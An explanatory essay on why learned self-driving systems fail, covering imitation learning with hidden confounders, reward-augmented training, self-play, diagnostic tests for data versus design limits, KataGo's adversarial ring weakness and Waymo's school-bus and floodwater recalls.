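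Whether unlimited recordings would cure causal confusion depends on how closely the misleading input follows the driver's action. In the dashboard example, the driver starts braking just before the light comes on. Those few frames show braking while the light is off, so a network with enough examples could learn to look for the pedestrian. If the input and the action always coincide, more recordings of the same kind can't separate them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes such a case, in which the network's inputs already include part of the value it has to predict. Copying that part is the exact solution, which "no amount of data removes".

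Experiments can show which inputs cause a driver's actions when recordings alone cannot. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. To choose among the resulting versions, they either let them act and kept those that earned the most reward, or asked an expert about situations where the versions disagreed. A version that waits for the car's own brake light before braking soon fails when it has to drive, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

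### What the driver saw and the recording lacks

A system that exactly copies a perfect driver's recorded behavior can still fail if the driver used information that the recording lacks. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film a highway from above. The recordings contain each car's position and speed, but not the tail lights that the driver behind was watching.

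In the simplified version, every variable has two values. Z stands for the recorded positions and speeds, L stands for the tail light, and the four combinations of Z and L are equally common. The driver always takes the right action.

| Z (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For every value of Z, the driver chose each action half the time. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies exactly picks at random and is right half the time, while the driver is always right. More drone recordings would only estimate that 50% more precisely. The example is artificial in order to isolate the problem, since real positions and speeds reveal a good deal about whether the car ahead is braking.

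Zhang and colleagues also proved exactly when a causal diagram (a drawing of what influences what) guarantees that imitation can work. The imitator needs a set of recorded inputs that, once taken into account, leave no hidden link between the driver's action and the result other than the action's own effect. A hidden cause is harmless if it affects only the choice, as when a driver picks one of two equally safe lanes out of habit. The tail light matters because it affects both what the driver does and whether that was the right thing to do. Even when the diagram can't guarantee that imitation will work, the particular numbers in the recordings can sometimes make it possible.

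A camera on the car would record the tail light, so that gap is easy to close. Gaps are harder to close when a driver responds to a siren, leans forward to look past a van, or knows that a school lets out at three. These cases differ from the sensor limits discussed earlier because the driver had the missing information, and the recordings include the driver's response but not the information that prompted it.

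In a hypothetical case, a driver can see past a parked lorry but the car's cameras can't. In 99 of 100 cases the road is clear and the driver pulls out. In the other, the driver sees an oncoming car and waits. A system that imitates the driver perfectly, but sees only what the cameras see, pulls out 99% of the time whether or not a car is coming, so about once in 100 cases it pulls out in front of one. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, pulling out is on average 10 times as bad as waiting. The car should wait or edge forward for a better view, but it won't learn that from recordings of a driver who could already see the road.

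Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) partly address this problem in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They distinguish things only the expert saw from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator saw, and use earlier observations to help separate their effects. Their method did better than earlier ones in simulated control tasks, but it needs those earlier observations to contain useful information. If the car ahead has been slowing for a second, the imitator can infer that its driver braked, but the same second of observations may contain no sign of an oncoming car hidden behind a lorry.

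### Adding a penalty for collisions

Reinforcement learning offers a way out of several of these problems, because it judges an action by what follows. Waymo researchers tested this in Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and trained networks to maximise

total reward + λ × (log-probability of the human driver's actions)

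where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward is simple. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and falls as it gets closer. A car that passes 40 centimetres from a parked van receives −0.6. Everything else about good driving has to come from the human examples. This matters most in rare scenes, where there are few examples but the penalty for a collision is the same as anywhere else.

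Another model scored each scene by how likely Waymo's planner was to crash or nearly crash in it. For the hardest 1% of test scenes, the table gives the share in which the simulated car hit something or left the road. In "closed-loop imitation", the network drives in the simulator during training and learns to make the whole drive resemble a human's. The last column gives the distance the car travelled along the route in all test scenes, relative to the human driver's distance.

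| Training method | Failures, trained on all scenes | Failures, trained on hardest 10% | Progress, trained on hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 9.74% | 5.79% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 7.28% | 4.21% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.29% | 4.33% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 3.72% | 2.59% | 88% |

Plain imitation failed 41% less often when it trained on the hardest scenes, with a sixteenth as many examples, which is good evidence for Mobileye's side of the argument about data. Adding the reward made a larger difference. When both methods trained on all scenes, imitation with the reward failed 62% less often than plain imitation. Together, the two changes cut failures by 73%.

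The combined method's gain came with slower driving. It covered only 88% of the human's distance, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something. Across all test scenes, most of them easy, it did no better than closed-loop imitation. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 occurred when a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. Such collisions accounted for 6 of 40 sampled failures with closed-loop imitation.

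Lu and colleagues also didn't test whether much more data would have brought plain imitation down to 2.59%. Their results show that the training objective matters for a given amount of data, which is useful to a company that can't collect a thousand times more recordings.

### Self-play

Self-play can train a driving network without any recordings of human driving. Every car in a simulator runs a copy of the same network, so the traffic improves as the network does. The network earns reward for making progress and loses it for collisions. If it stays stopped because it was stopped a moment ago, it earns nothing for progress, so training should remove this inertia problem.

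The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. But the network learned by practice in a simulator that represents the world as objects and lanes, so it never had to recognise anything in a camera image. Copies of the same network also drove the other cars. The same paper describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software, but the resulting networks did not match Gigaflow's performance.

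*SPACeR* (2025) identifies the main objection to training cars only on reward, which is that they may drive unlike people and fail to coordinate with them. For example, two copies of a network could learn to decide who goes first at a junction by a rule that no human driver would recognise.

A little recorded human driving seems to help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often a driving network caused collisions in simulated traffic that follows a simple rule-based model. After training by self-play on 100 maps, the network caused a collision in 28.9% of tests. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. It is unclear why more human driving helped less, but the amount isn't what matters most here.

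Adding maps helped far more. With no recordings of human driving, the at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% with ten maps to 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so the improvement seems to have stopped. Self-play still depends on recorded data, but that data is maps rather than human driving. It also won't produce a fallen motorcyclist unless the simulator can represent one.

### Closed-loop training in 2026

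Self-play is hard to apply directly to a network that drives from camera images. *OPTED* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of practice steps, and that the simulator has to generate new images for each one. OPTED uses a method close to DAgger, in which the camera network drives and a teacher that needs no images labels the situations the camera network reaches. *DriveZero* (2026) avoids placing the camera network in a simulator. Another network first learns by reinforcement learning, and the camera network then learns to reproduce its paths.

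Xiaomi's engineers trained their network inside a learned world model instead. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions than a strong end-to-end system in 1,000 simulated scenes. This approach risks teaching the network to exploit errors in the simulated world, such as drivers who always give way.

Cars on the road can supply similar experience when a supervising driver takes over. Each takeover shows what a person would do in a situation that the software created, which ordinary human driving can't show. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) tested this in five kinds of difficult scene. The original network succeeded in 70.9% of closed-loop tests. Imitating the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, which removed 15% of the failures. Correcting flaws in the takeovers before training raised it to 81.6%, which removed 37%. Data from the right situations is therefore not enough if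 the network copies a driver who reacted late. In one scene, the original network braked at 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian. The improved network braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

These methods have their own problems. Over three training runs, the final policy in *Lao Siji* still had 44 at-fault front collisions, many of them with crossing or oncoming traffic at junctions. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing was known, the car was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The project's rules for the car's pace may be partly responsible. A badly chosen rule or reward can cause the same mistake at every junction, and more practice under it won't correct the mistake.

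### Where the limits lie

With unlimited capacity and unlimited recordings, a network could learn to take each action exactly as often as human drivers do, given what the recordings contain. If the recordings included everything that mattered to the drivers, compounding error would disappear, because the car would never leave the situations that people reach. The car would still drive as badly as the people did, and would pass a stopped school bus as often as they did, because its training objective is to imitate them.

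If the recordings lack something the drivers used, the limit lies in what was recorded. Training with a reward can teach the car to be careful behind the lorry, but the car still can't detect whether anything is coming. In Zhang's tail-light example, a reward wouldn't help at all, because no rule based on position and speed does better than chance, so the car would need a new input. If a misleading input always coincides with the driver's action, the limit lies in how the learner generalises. Finding out which input matters then requires letting the car act or changing its inputs.

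Despite these failures, the networks themselves may be capable of driving well. In Waymo's experiment, networks of similar design learned from the same recordings and failed far less often when the training objective also penalized collisions. Tesla and Wayve can accept this evidence and still defend learning from data, as long as the data includes what happens when their own software drives.

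## How to tell a shortage of data from a limit of the design

Suppose a company's car often fails to brake for fallen motorcyclists, and for pedestrians when driving toward a low sun. The engineers could collect more recordings, add radar, enlarge the network or rewrite the reward function, but the failures alone don't show which of these would work. Six kinds of test can narrow the choice, though each can also point to the wrong cause.

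### Adding targeted data in steps

The engineers train the same network several times, with ten times as many targeted examples each time, and measure how often it fails in new scenes of the same kind. They then fit the curve

failure rate = floor + A × n^(−a)

where n is the number of targeted examples, a is the scaling exponent and A sets the size of the part that shrinks. The table shows hypothetical results for the two problems, with the curve's prediction for one more step.

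| Targeted examples | Fallen motorcyclists | Pedestrians in glare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 10.6% |
| 100,000 (predicted) | 2.5% | 10.2% |

The motorcyclist failure rate halves at every step, which fits a floor of zero and an exponent of 0.30. The glare failure rate falls from 20% to 12.5% to 10.6%. Its excess over 10% shrinks to about a quarter at each step, so the fitted floor is 10%. More recordings should keep reducing the motorcyclist failures but would hardly reduce the glare failures.

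When each dataset is larger than the last by the same factor, three failure rates e₁, e₂ and e₃ give the floor directly:

floor = (e₁e₃ − e₂²) ÷ (e₁ + e₃ − 2e₂)

The result is very sensitive to chance. With 400 trials per rate, a rate near 10% has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 1.5 percentage points. The last two glare figures differ by only 1.9 points, so they are barely distinguishable. If the middle figure had been one standard error higher, at about 14.2%, the formula would have given a floor of about 5% instead of 10%.

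A curve with no floor, passing through 19%, 14% and 10.3%, also stays within one standard error of every glare measurement. It predicts 7.6% at the next step. If 4,000 trials at each of the three existing sizes gave the same measured rates, they would count against that curve by about three standard errors. Running them is probably cheaper than finding another 90,000 pedestrians in glare. But the trials have to be different scenes, because 4,000 small variations on twenty scenes contain much less information than the standard error formula assumes.

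Three measurements also can't show whether the formula is right, because its three adjustable numbers can usually be set to fit them exactly. Naumann and colleagues used a better procedure for NVIDIA's driving networks. They fitted four formulas to the smaller datasets and kept the one that best predicted the results from larger ones. Even so, their curve for turning predicted that 2,789 hours of driving would give an accuracy that needed 8,192 hours. For lane changes, the curve overestimated the hours needed, predicting 10,000.

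Even if the error floor is zero, more data isn't necessarily the best remedy. With a scaling exponent of 0.30, reducing the failure rate on fallen motorcyclists from 5% to 0.5% would take about 2,100 times as many examples, or 21 million.

### What an error floor can mean

Suppose further trials confirm the 10% floor in glare. Because the engineers varied only the number of examples, the result would apply to the combination of inputs, labels, training objective, network, training procedure and test they used. They couldn't conclude from it that the cameras caused the floor.

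Wrong labels alone could produce it. The people who labelled the recordings looked at the same washed-out images, so they may have marked some roads as empty when a pedestrian was there. If one test label in ten is wrong, even a perfect driver will be marked as failing 10% of the tests. Wrong labels in the training data could also teach the network to keep driving when it should stop, and a larger archive labelled by the same people would contain the same kind of mistakes.

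If the human drivers in the recordings didn't slow down in glare, the objective could be responsible, because the network learned to copy them. Or the network may be too small to pick out a faint outline. The floor can contain irreducible, approximation and optimisation error, and one curve can't separate them.

The new examples may also be too alike. Ten thousand recordings from one avenue at sunset cover fewer situations than a thousand from across a country. The error curve would then level off because of how the company collected its data, and more varied data would reduce errors further without changing the car's design.

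To find out why the error rate levels off at a floor despite more data, the engineers have to change one other thing at a time and measure the floor again. They could correct the labels, add radar, penalise near misses or enlarge the network. If correcting the test labels alone lowers the floor from 10% to 3%, most of the errors measured at the floor came from wrong labels rather than from the car.

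### Training on the failures themselves

A quicker test is to train the network on some of the scenes in which it fails. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) introduced this method for networks that process language. The researcher takes a network that does well on its original test set but badly on a harder one, trains it further on a small part of the harder set, and then tests it on the rest of that set and on the original one.

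If the network now does well on both the original test and the harder set, the original data probably lacked variety. If it doesn't improve on the harder set, the paper infers a fundamental weakness in the model. If it gets worse on the original test, the two sets somehow contradict each other. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) instead interprets that last result as a sign that the network has fitted the new examples too closely.

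Engineers should first check that the network can learn the clips it failed on. If it keeps failing on them after repeated training, the number of examples isn't the immediate problem. The labels may conflict, the inputs may lack the necessary information, the network may be too small or the training may have gone wrong. Success is less informative, because a large network can memorise a few hundred clips without learning anything general.

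The engineers therefore also need variations that they kept out of training, and they should hold back whole places and events, not single frames. Suppose failures fall from 60% to 2% on the training clips but only from 60% to 50% on the held-out variations. In that case, the network has mostly memorised the clips. More varied examples might still help, so this result alone doesn't prove a limit of the design.

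Retraining can cut held-out failures to 5% but cause new errors, such as braking for rubbish bags. Training on the old and new scenes together can show why. If the network then handles both, it had only forgotten the old scenes or overfitted to the new ones. If it still confuses motorcyclists with rubbish bags, the labels may conflict, or the network may lack the information or capacity to tell them apart.

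This test can also overstate the role of data. Marcus's copying network would pass after training on odd numbers, but changing its design also fixes it. When a failure can be fixed either way, it is useful to compare how many other failures each fix prevents.

### Asking people to act on the same sensor record

Engineers can help test whether the car's inputs contain enough information for the right decision by showing people what the car received up to the moment it had to act and asking whether it should brake. The images must have the same resolution and cover the same few seconds as the car's, without the sounds or wider view a driver would have had.

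If people watching the recorded clips reliably choose the right action, the recordings held enough information and the cause of the error lies later in the system. The test also needs to include similar scenes in which braking would be wrong, because someone who knows that every clip ended in a crash can get a perfect score by always saying "brake." With 100 glare clips that contain a pedestrian and 100 similar clips that don't, the engineers can count both missed pedestrians and needless stops.

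A person's failure to see a difference in the sensor data is harder to interpret than a success. People are poor at reading lidar points or raw light counts, and a network might detect a difference that they can't. They may also make mistakes. The remote assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer about the school bus, but that doesn't show that the car's cameras had failed to record the bus's signals.

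In a modular system, engineers can repeat the test at each interface. If people choose correctly from the video but not from the boxes that perception sends to the planner, the system lost necessary information between the video and the boxes, and more training of the planner wouldn't restore it. This would be direct evidence for Elluswamy's complaint about hand-made interfaces, at least for that scene.

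### Replacing one part with perfect information

In simulation, the engineers know where every object is, so they can give the planner the true positions instead of perception's estimates. If the car then brakes for the motorcyclist, better perception would have prevented the failure. If it still doesn't brake, they can also replace the predicted movements with the true ones.

Suppose the car fails in 100 simulated scenes. Giving it the true positions of objects prevents 55 of the failures, and also giving it their true movements prevents another 25. The remaining 20 must come from the planner, its objective or the rules that connect the parts. The Uber car in Tempe would probably have kept its one-second braking delay even with a perfect classifier, so this test could have revealed that fault separately from any classification errors.

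The split between 55 and 25 may depend on the order of the replacements. Some scenes need both, and the method counts those under whichever replacement came last. Engineers should therefore try each replacement alone and then both together.

Perfect information can also make a trained planner do worse. A planner trained on noisy boxes may have learned to keep an extra margin for uncertain ones, and it will never have seen inputs that are all certain. "True movements" are hard to define in a closed-loop test, because the other drivers would react if the car did something different. And even if a perfect perception system would prevent a failure, more data might not be enough to build one, because the missing information might require another sensor.

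### Changing the network and the data separately

The most direct test is to change the network and the data one at a time. By this test, network size partly explains why Naumann and colleagues' error curve flattened, since a larger network needed far less data. It probably doesn't explain the plateau in their closed-loop results, which remained with a larger planning component.

The engineers should also try the new data and the new network together. Suppose the failure rate is 12% at the start, 11% with new data alone, 11% with a new network alone and 4% with both. Someone who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither was worth much. The old network may have been too small to use the new data, while the new network had little to learn from the old data.

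New architectures rarely get a fair comparison, because engineers have spent years tuning the training for the old one. In August 2026, for example, KataGo's developers began switching the open-source Go program's main training run to transformers, a different type of network. In September they reported that training problems were probably keeping the new networks weaker than they should be. A new design may therefore do poorly because of its training, or do well because it used more computing power. Repeating each run with different random starting values helps to show whether the difference between the designs is larger than chance would produce.

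### Reading the network's internal values

A linear probe, the simple classifier that Jeon and colleagues used, can show whether a network's internal values contain a particular fact. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses probes to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a "perceptual failure", the probe can't find the fact in the network's last layer, and a better vision component might help. In a "cognitive failure", the probe finds the fact but the model still answers wrongly. The paper suggests changing how training connects what the model sees to the words it uses.

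Finding a fact in a network's internal values doesn't show that the network uses it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied vision-language models that have to choose between what an image shows and what is usually true. When a model called a blue banana yellow, its internal values had encoded blue almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. Across 3,451 model-image pairs, the strength of this encoding was barely better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right, scoring 0.528 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' vision wasn't the weak point, though more pictures of blue bananas might still help.

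A probe's success can also mislead, because the probe may have learned to make the prediction itself. If it can predict a vehicle's next position from the raw inputs, it may also do so from the network's internal values, even if the network has learned nothing useful about traffic. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained one probe on the raw inputs and another on the internal values, and credited the driving network only with the difference in performance. Their probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would be in, one to four seconds ahead.

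For their imitation network, this difference grew up to about 10,000 training scenes and then levelled off. More data helped the network ignore distant vehicles, but it still gave similar weight to nearby vehicles coming closer and nearby vehicles moving away.

Jeon and colleagues' experiment links errors in prediction to errors in planning. They altered each network's predictions of other vehicles, then used a second probe to read the path it planned for its own car. The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for a network trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for one that predicts traffic, about as often as in the imitation network. These networks evidently use their predictions of other vehicles, at least some of the time.

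This is weaker evidence that correcting a mistake would prevent a crash. In 147 of the 181 cases across all three networks, the researchers made the network predict a conflict that wasn't there. They corrected a real error in only 34. They also read the new plan from the network's internal values instead of letting the car drive it. The natural next step would be to make the same corrections during closed-loop driving and count the collisions. If the collisions stop, the engineers should work on prediction, though they would still have to find out whether it needs more data, a different objective or a different network.

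### Three attempts to repair a Go program

The most thorough test of whether data or architecture explains a persistent weakness comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but in 2023 researchers trained an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring by surrounding it while KataGo still evaluates it as safe.

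Both Go players see every stone, so missing inputs can't explain KataGo's weakness to the attack. Even a novice who sees the same board can learn to defend against it. The fault must lie in KataGo's training, its network or the search it uses to choose moves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, which was to start some of the program's practice games from positions that contained rings (0.08% of games at first, later a few tenths of a percent). The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers let the attacker adapt to it, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence.

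The researchers next tried to repair KataGo over nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained it against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker used in its training, but newly trained attackers kept finding weaknesses.

Finally, they trained a vision transformer to replace KataGo's convolutional network, because a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives results against attackers trained for each defence. "Visits" are roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than any human.

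| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | A new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

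The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race version won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But no defence held against every attacker, and most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to defend against.

### What the Go results show about blaming the architecture

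Before the transformer experiment, there was good reason to blame convolution. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu, who wrote KataGo, explained that each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A network can count the empty points next to a group by passing running totals along the group's stones. If the stones form a ring, the totals can travel all the way round and include the same points again, which makes the group look safer than it is.

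When Wu edited a position to break the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, KataGo judged it correctly. This showed that the ring triggered the error, but not that convolution was the reason. KataGo also had little chance to learn about such rings, which Wu estimated occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

The transformer's defeat shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. The transformer learned from its own games instead of KataGo's, so the experiment didn't keep the training data exactly the same.

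A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One network used only convolution, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network then played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

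So the architecture matters, even though replacing it didn't remove the weakness in Tseng's experiment. But Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against the original attacker, which the retrained KataGo also beat every time. Their result doesn't show how well the mixed network would do against an attacker that adapts to it. KataGo's official networks are now transformers too, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient, but they list no test on rings in their update log.

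More examples have also reduced KataGo's errors without eliminating them. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the problem "unsolved", because rings can differ in size, in the groups inside them and in the fights around them, and these differences multiply. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he says that KataGo doesn't carry over enough of what it learns from ordinary fights to fights that involve rings. This is a limit in how KataGo generalises, and training data with few rings makes it much worse.

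Any one of these experiments alone could have led to the wrong conclusion. Retraining worked against the original attacker, which suggested a simple shortage of data, while Wu's edited positions pointed to a fault of convolution. To blame an architecture, researchers need to show that changing only the architecture removes the failure, and that a search for new versions of the failure finds none.

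The Go results are probably too pessimistic for cars, because they involve an attacker who chooses the positions. Suppose retraining fixes 99% of the ring positions that KataGo misjudges. An opponent who can find the other 1% may still win most games, but one who meets ring positions by chance will benefit a hundred times less often than before. Road users are mostly like the second opponent, so a car can become much safer even if its developers never find every version of a failure.

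After repairing a failure, a carmaker could have a simulator search for new versions of it and record how much searching it takes. If the repaired network handles only the original scenes, it has probably learned little. If new failures become harder to find with each round of repairs, and the same failures also become rarer on the road, the carmaker has good evidence that its training is working.

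### Matching the symptom to a test

The table gives a starting point for each common result. The causes in the middle column are only the most likely ones, and several can be present at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Failures keep falling as targeted examples are added | Too few examples | Predict the next failure rate, add the examples and check it |
| Failures level off, and people can't choose correctly from the same record | Information missing from the inputs | Add a sensor or camera view and measure the floor again |
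| Failures level off, but people choose correctly | Labels, objective, network or lack of variety in the data | Change each one alone, then in combination |
| The network fails even on clips it has trained on | Conflicting labels, missing inputs, too small a network or faulty training | Check the labels, then train a larger network on the same clips |
| The network learns the clips but fails on new variations | Too little variety, or poor generalisation | Compare more varied data with a new design trained on the old data |
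| A repair causes errors in other scenes | Forgetting, or scenes the network can't tell apart | Train on the old and new scenes together |
| The failure disappears when the planner receives true positions | Perception, or information lost at the interface | Ask people to choose from the video and then from perception's output |
| The failure remains with true positions and movements | Planner, objective or system rules | Change the reward or the rule and repeat the closed-loop test |
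| A probe finds the hazard, but the car ignores it | The network doesn't use what it has encoded | Change the internal value and see whether the car's driving changes |
| The car predicts recordings well but drives badly | Training covers only situations that human drivers reached | Add corrected examples from the car's own driving |

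## What happened when robotaxi companies tried to fix known failures

Robotaxi companies seldom publish tests like these, but they do fix known failures, and later driving on public roads can show whether those failures recur. Waymo's fixes are the easiest to follow because it has issued software recalls, and each recall in the United States requires a dated report to NHTSA describing the fault and the remedy.

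These repairs are badly controlled experiments. Waymo has not published which networks it retrained in the cases below, or on what data. Its fleet also kept growing. The school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488, including a newer generation. Incidents could become more frequent even if each car drove better. An incident that looks like the old failure may also have a new cause. Successful repairs are probably underreported, since they give regulators and newspapers little to report.

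| Known failure | Remedy | What it changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | Software | More violations, including in January 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | Restrictions from 20 April 2026 | Operational design domain | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions in April and May, then an update on 16–29 June 2026 | Operational design domain, then software and operations | Eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November |
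| Entering closed freeway lanes | Update on 6 November 2026, then a national freeway pause | Software, then operational design domain | Three entries between the update and the pause |
| Moving off against police hand signals | Update completed 6 November 2026 | Software | Too recent to judge |

### School buses in Austin

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing while the stop arm is out, so the school district could count violations itself instead of relying on Waymo.

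Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on, the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November instead of waiting for its next regular release. The new software no longer put clearing the way for a priority vehicle ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. It also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

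On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that they had counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

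Those five violations don't prove that the fix had failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the letter doesn't list each car's software version. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Some of the difference between 12 and 19 must come from what each side counted, as a violation on film doesn't always lead to a citation. But some cars may also have passed buses for other reasons. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the faulty release. If so, removing the fault would only bring the rate back to its earlier level.

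On 24 November 2025, NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours and whether it had an appropriate fix for its cars illegally passing school buses in Austin (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, but it considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios (2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). That month it tested its software around the Austin school district's buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 illegal passes by 20 January 2026.

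The district counted five more violations in about eight weeks, after counting 19 in about thirteen. The weekly rate fell, but schools were probably closed for three of the eight weeks. At the old rate of about 1.5 a week, five school weeks would have brought 7.5 violations on average, with about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer. The failure continued after the fix, but these counts can't show whether the fix made it rarer.

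The December sessions are the closest public example of adding targeted data for a known failure, but they are weak evidence about whether such data works. Waymo hasn't published how many encounters it recorded or whether it trained on them, and a network trained on them might not have reached the cars by January. The best-documented violation in January also had a cause that recordings of buses might not have addressed.

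### The wrong answer on 12 January

At 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a question about the bus's signals to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, and another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The stop arms were still out when the Waymo car drove on, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

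The car had stopped correctly, then acted on a wrong answer. It didn't move off to clear the way for the bus, so November's fix could hardly have prevented this violation. A company that counted only violations would record the old failure recurring, even though the engineering problem was new.

More training might have let the car classify the signals with enough confidence that it didn't send the assistant a request. Waymo could also have changed the system's design, for example by keeping the car stationary while its own sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. A clearer view or more practice for the assistant was another option. Outsiders can't tell which change would have helped most, because NTSB's account doesn't describe what the assistant saw or the car's level of confidence in its classification.

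Suppose that cars ask for help at 1% of stopped buses and that assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. One encounter in 5,000 then ends in a violation, even if the driving software makes no other mistakes. Better training could halve the number of questions and therefore the number of violations. Requiring a second assistant to agree before the car moves would reduce violations much more if the two made mistakes independently, and it would need no driving data.

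### The regulator's count a year later

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the school-bus fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It covers 2,895 cars (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The agency had identified "a large number" of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is not public, and the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*).

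Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the ten weeks before the fix and 15 in the 35 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. Waymo's fleet had also grown, which would tend to increase the number of incidents. Still, the majority rules out Waymo's December 2025 claim that the fixes already in place were enough.

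Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. A fix may eventually have worked, but schools were closed all summer and police don't cite every violation. Even if the cars have stopped illegally passing school buses, the public record doesn't show which change was responsible. Waymo could have retrained a network, rewritten a rule or given its remote assistants new instructions.

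### Driving into floodwater

The flood recall began with one incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. That day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and describes the restrictions as an interim remedy.

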